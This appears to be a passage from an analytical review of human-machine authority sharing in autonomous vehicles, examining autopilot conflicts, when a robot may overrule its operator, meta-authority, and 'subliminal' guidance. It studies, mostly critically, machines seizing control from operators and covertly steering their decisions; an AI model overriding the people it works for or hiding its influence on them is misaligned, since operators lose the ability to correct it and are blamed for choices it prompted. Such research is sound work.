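In the "interrupted descent" conflict, air traffic control told the pilot to speed up while descending. Near maximum speed the autopilot should have climbed, but the target altitude was below the aircraft, so the autopilot levelled off instead. Of the nine pilots who faced this conflict, eight detected it and one solved it. Only one said he had understood what the autopilot was doing. Like the Ressac team, the others thought it had failed.

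The model treated these three conflicts alike, but the pilots did not find them equally hard. Pizziol and colleagues suggest that the pilots missed the climb because they were busy programming the autopilot, and caught the disconnection because they were watching the altimeter as they neared their target. The interrupted descent combined two hidden transitions, which probably made it harder to understand. But every pilot met the conflicts in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the type of conflict from the effect of the workload at that point in the flight.

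The test of the model was easy to pass. The researchers decided in advance that their hypothesis would hold if some pilots failed to solve a conflict, so a single failure could have been enough. They also didn't compare the three transitions with others that the model had classified as harmless. The experiment supports the claim that the model can find real problems, but it doesn't show how many the model misses. Pizziol and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that it finds them all.

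Pizziol and colleagues suggest that designers change the autopilot's logic, improve its feedback or train pilots regularly. Changing the logic isn't always possible, because an autopilot has to disconnect when the aircraft leaves the range of speeds it can control. Training looks doubtful as a main defence, since these pilots had practised all three recoveries shortly before the flight. Better feedback might have helped most with the interrupted descent, where pilots could see that something was wrong but not why. The researchers propose displaying a message that the aircraft has levelled off because its speed is too high and the selected vertical speed is inconsistent, but they did not test it.

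## Should the machine ever overrule its operator?

Tessier and Dehais wanted a person in charge because algorithms fail in situations nobody foresaw, some decisions have to be made by a person, and the operator must be able to take over. But their 2012 paper also describes the machine taking a task away from the operator when her action violates a constraint, for instance by pushing an aircraft beyond its flight limits, or when the link to her has failed. The group's work on attentional tunnelling suggests that the machine could also take over when she doesn't know that anything is wrong.

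A lost link is the easiest case, because there is nobody to overrule until the link returns. Aviation already accepts some overrides when a constraint is violated. Tessier and Dehais cite automatic flight-limit protection, in which the autopilot can take over from the crew. That software needs information about what the aircraft can do, but not about what the crew are trying to achieve.

Overruling an operator who is unaware of a danger is harder to justify, because telling her may be enough. The two operators who kept driving the ground robot after the countermeasure knew about the danger but disagreed with the robot's estimate of how much time they had. The experimenters had only simulated the failure, so nobody could check which was right. To justify overruling them, one would have to argue that their instructions required an immediate return, or that the robot could judge the battery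 more accurately than they could.

### Is the operator still master of the mission?

In October 2008, Mercier and colleagues wrote that the operator remains master of the mission, in the sense that the vehicle constantly adjusts its plan to hers. If adding her orders to the plan reveals a danger she hasn't assessed or information she has overlooked, the vehicle can warn her. By 2010, they had designed the authority controller to do more than warn. It could either accept an unexpected change of control or counter it if the change threatened to violate certain constraints. In their steering example, the ground robot takes control in an emergency and ends up with more authority than it started with.

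One way to reconcile the two positions is to separate goals from means. Gros, Tessier and Pichevin (2012), in *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, describe a robot's autonomy as one of means only, because people set its goals. On this view, a robot that takes over the steering to avoid a collision leaves the operator in charge of the mission. But the distinction doesn't resolve the battery failure case, where returning to base meant abandoning the operator's target.

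Advance consent seems a better basis for overrides. If the operator or her commander decides before the mission which constraints the vehicle may enforce against her, an override carries out an earlier human decision. She would also need to know which resources the vehicle can never take and when she will get her authority back, and the 2010 procedure specifies neither. Some roles rule out overrides. Ressac's safety pilot had to be able to take control at any moment, so the helicopter's software could never have had a control guarantee over the flight controls.

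The group's trials don't show how operators react to a real override. In the countermeasure trial, the resource graph gave the robot pre-emptability over the steering and gave the operator only access. Operators should therefore have been unable to keep driving, but two of them did, so the robot evidently didn't enforce the authority the graph assigned to it.

### Meta-authority

The 2010 papers left open the question of "meta-authority", or what justifies a gain or loss of authority. A conflict in the resource graph shows that the current plan no longer works, but it doesn't show which agent should prevail. The group had criticised Schurr and colleagues for the same omission.

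Mercier and colleagues expected several difficulties in letting a machine take resources from a person, including getting operators to accept it. The 2025 review *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* cites Calhoun's 2022 summary of experiments comparing automation that people adjust with automation that adjusts itself. People tended to prefer making the adjustments themselves. The review notes that this gives them extra decisions and more work, so their preference doesn't show that they would perform better.

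In the 2010 procedure, only the on-board planner changes the authority relation, and the operator has no way to restore pre-emptability she has lost. By the group's 2012 definitions, this part of the design is closer to adaptive autonomy, where the machine alone decides, than to mixed initiative.

For armed robots, Gros and colleagues proposed a contract between the robot and its operator, with clauses based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Under the contract, the two monitor each other, and either one loses authority if it violates the terms. If one detects that the other is likely to cause an accident, such as by aiming at a civilian, and does nothing, both are equally responsible. They would also let the robot take over a task the operator has neglected, such as returning to base when fuel is short, or take authority from an operator too tired or stressed to do the job.

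A contract is clearer than a general appeal to safety, but it is hard to apply when the rules conflict. Gros and colleagues give the example of a soldier who is ordered not to hurt any civilian and to neutralise any armed person, and then meets an armed civilian. In an ethical conflict like this, they would give authority to the operator, while the robot displays relevant information and checks that she respects the laws of war. The software therefore has to distinguish a breach of the rules from a conflict between them. If it treated aiming at the armed civilian as a breach, it would take away a decision that Gros and colleagues wanted the operator to make.

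The researchers planned to test some of this in two simulated battlefield scenarios, with hostile acts such as throwing rocks or planting explosives. They would induce the operator to behave immorally and expected the robot to detect this and take authority. Because the software couldn't yet observe the operator, they were evaluating particular actions in advance. A successful test would show that the robot could enforce its designers' judgements, without showing whether those judgements were right.

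The proposal also has to fit French military policy. In an interview published by ONERA, Claude Barrouil, head of its information processing branch, said the armed forces insist that people keep the final decision on using a weapon and want no ambiguity about how the human and the machine share authority. A robot that could only block a shot might meet that requirement, since a person would still have to approve every use of the weapon, but one that took over the weapon and chose its own response would not.

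Tessier is one of the members of the Defence Ethics Committee, whose *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* distinguishes fully autonomous lethal weapons from partially autonomous ones that remain under human control. Transferring authority during a mission could blur this distinction, because a weapon under human control at launch might not stay that way.

Tessier was still working on the criteria for takeover several years later. She and her co-authors (Grinbaum, Chatila et al., 2017) summarised the robotics recommendations of CERNA, a French commission on research ethics in computing. They ask when a machine should take control from its operator, when it should stop an operator impaired by workload, stress or emotion from retaking control, and whether objective, measurable criteria exist for these decisions. They recommend that researchers specify when a takeover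 is allowed or mandatory, which leaves the researchers on each project to find their own criteria.

### Who measures capability?

Tessier and Dehais ended their 2012 paper with a different aim, giving authority to "the most capable agent in the current context". The October 2008 paper similarly proposed that each agent take the tasks for which it has the competence, means and time.

In the group's architecture, the vehicle's software would have to make this comparison. It can check its own sensors and battery, but its evidence about the operator comes mainly from her inputs, her gaze and perhaps her heart rate. These may show where her attention is, but little about the quality of her judgement. An operator who stares at the video may be suffering from attentional tunnelling, or she may have noticed something the vehicle's sensors missed. Tessier and Dehais acknowledge that no model of human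 decision-making is available.

The software's estimate of its own capability may also be unreliable. In a situation its designers didn't foresee, this estimate is likely to fail along with the rest of the software, because it depends on the same sensors and models. The software could then rate itself more capable than the operator when the operator most needs to correct it.

CERNA's *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014) ("ethics of robotics research") gives the example of a robot that can perform first aid and decide when to start. The robot might misread the situation and intervene when it shouldn't. A basic safeguard is to require a person's approval before certain actions, but this doesn't help if nobody can respond. CERNA also notes that retaking control is different when the user's body or judgement is impaired.

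Some recent systems try to account for the machine's own uncertainty. *SPIRIT* (2026) describes a robotic manipulator whose operator uses a haptic device, a controller that lets her feel forces. The command sent to the robot is

F = αF_h + (1 − α)F_a

where F_h is the human's input, F_a is the autonomy's input, and α is the human's share of authority. The system sets α by comparing the uncertainty of its deep-learning perception with a threshold. It also shows the operator how uncertain it is.

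This could help when the robot's perception is wrong and its uncertainty estimate reflects that, but not when the perception is wrong and the estimated uncertainty is low. Blending with α at 0.5 also cancels out equal and opposite inputs. That may be harmless for a stationary arm, but not for a UAV whose operator steers left around an obstacle while the autopilot steers right. Tessier's group avoided this problem by treating steering as a resource that only one agent can use at a time.

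*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) compares a method that takes capability into account with three others: no assistance, a constant 50/50 split, and assistance based only on confidence about what the person intends. Twelve people used a handheld controller to make a robot pick up, place and stack objects. Half of the 192 trials were "out of distribution", meaning they differed from the conditions the system was built for. These trials test a capability measure more fairly than familiar tasks do, because the system's estimate of its own capability is most likely to be wrong in them. But everyone did the unassisted trials first, so practice could explain part of any advantage the assisted methods had over manual control.

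Researchers are still studying how to measure the operator for UAVs too. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) assessed decision support that uses an eye-tracker in a simulated UAV system. Using gaze data to support decisions is more modest than using it to override the operator, since a false reading would lead to bad advice but wouldn't take control away from the operator.

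Even an accurate comparison of capability would not account for the harm a mistake could do. Suppose the software estimates a probability p that a takeover is needed, and that a needless takeover would do harm N and a missed one harm M. The software should take over only when pM is greater than (1 − p)N, which means that p must exceed N/(N + M). If a needless takeover would do nine times as much harm as a missed one, p must exceed 90%. The right threshold for avoiding a wall may therefore be quite different from the threshold for abandoning a search.

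### "Subliminal" guidance

Mercier and colleagues wrote in 2010 that letting a machine take over from a person would require ways to influence her actions without disturbing her. One of their examples was "subliminal" guidance, a term they put in quotation marks and didn't define. Tessier and Dehais repeated the suggestion in 2012. The idea is attractive because such guidance wouldn't take away the operator's video, as the countermeasure does. The term may have referred to something as mild as slightly brightening one part of the display.

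If the operator can't notice the guidance, though, she can't refuse it. The two operators who kept driving after the battery message could do so because the message was explicit. The operator could agree before the mission to some kinds of influence, but her consent would be general, and she wouldn't know when the software was influencing her.

Hidden guidance would also make the authority relation misleading. The Petri net might show that the operator has pre-emptability over the steering while the software is affecting where she steers. Under the proposal by Gros and colleagues, an operator who has authority over the robot is responsible for any accident its use causes, so she could be blamed for an action the software prompted. She also couldn't monitor the robot as their contract requires.

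Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues (2019), in *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions*, distinguish who performs a function, who has authority over it, and who is responsible for the outcome, which designers often combine. They apply this distinction to a level of automation where the computer acts unless the human vetoes it in time. The human is responsible if she uses the veto, and the computer is responsible if she doesn't. This division makes sense only if her decision is her own, which hidden guidance would put in doubt. In practice, the computer's responsibility also has to pass to someone who can answer for it, such as the designer.

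Grinbaum and colleagues recommend that researchers ensure robots make no decisions without the operator's knowledge. That seems incompatible with truly subliminal guidance, since choosing to influence the operator is itself a decision. They don't discuss the earlier suggestion, so their recommendation isn't evidence that Tessier had explicitly rejected it.

### Other ways to divide control

*Conception de l'Interaction Homme-Machine et Partage d'Autorité* ("designing human-machine interaction and authority sharing") argues that most uninhabited air systems have only a fully manual and a fully automatic mode, and proposes adding several "operative modes" in between. Designers define these modes after analysing the operator's tasks and the capabilities of both the user and the automation. The mode changes with the context, for example after a breakdown, during replanning or as workload increases.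 The paper applies the method to managing a drone's trajectory.

With fixed modes, people assess capability before the mission, when they have time to disagree and run tests. The operator can also learn in advance when the machine may take over, which makes her consent more meaningful. Fixed modes also involve far fewer cases. In the group's model, each resource has six possible authority states, so the four resources in the steering example have 6⁴, or 1,296, possible combinations. Many of these may never occur, but a designer would have to show that. Fixed modes are still open to the group's objection that a mission may produce a situation no mode fits. As a compromise, modes could limit which resources can change hands, and the authority controller could work within those limits.

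*Toward a Petri Net Based Model to Control Conflicts of Autonomy* is closer to the group's method. It describes each part of a human-machine system by its competence, availability and prescription, which are roughly what it can do, whether it is free to act and what it is supposed to do. Petri nets represent all three and help control conflicts between them. The paper presents a feasibility study with a car driver and an automated speed control system.

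Suppose such a system is switched on and can hold 130 km/h, but the limit is 110. It has the competence and the availability to control the speed, but holding 130 would break a prescription. The phrase "most capable agent" doesn't capture this distinction, because an agent may be very good at something it isn't allowed to do. Tessier's group could represent the speed limit as a constraint in the resource graph, provided the designers remembered to include it.

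Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, come closest to a mathematical answer to the meta-authority question. Their method, Flip-Team, treats each switch of control as a joint decision by the human and the machine to minimise a shared cost. It includes the operator's "override propensity", or how likely she is to intervene, and calculates a threshold at which her intervention is worth its cost. The software can estimate this propensity from her interventions during the task, so it needs no calibration beforehand.

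Banik and Hovakimyan tested Flip-Team on keeping a quadrotor, a four-rotor UAV, at a set altitude. It scored better than leaving either the human or the autonomy in control the whole time. This supports switching control during a task, at least when designers can express success as a numerical score. Altitude suits this because the error is easy to measure. In the ground-robot trial, someone would have had to decide how much an unread target mattered compared with the risk of a dead battery, and the two operators who kept driving might not have accepted that decision.
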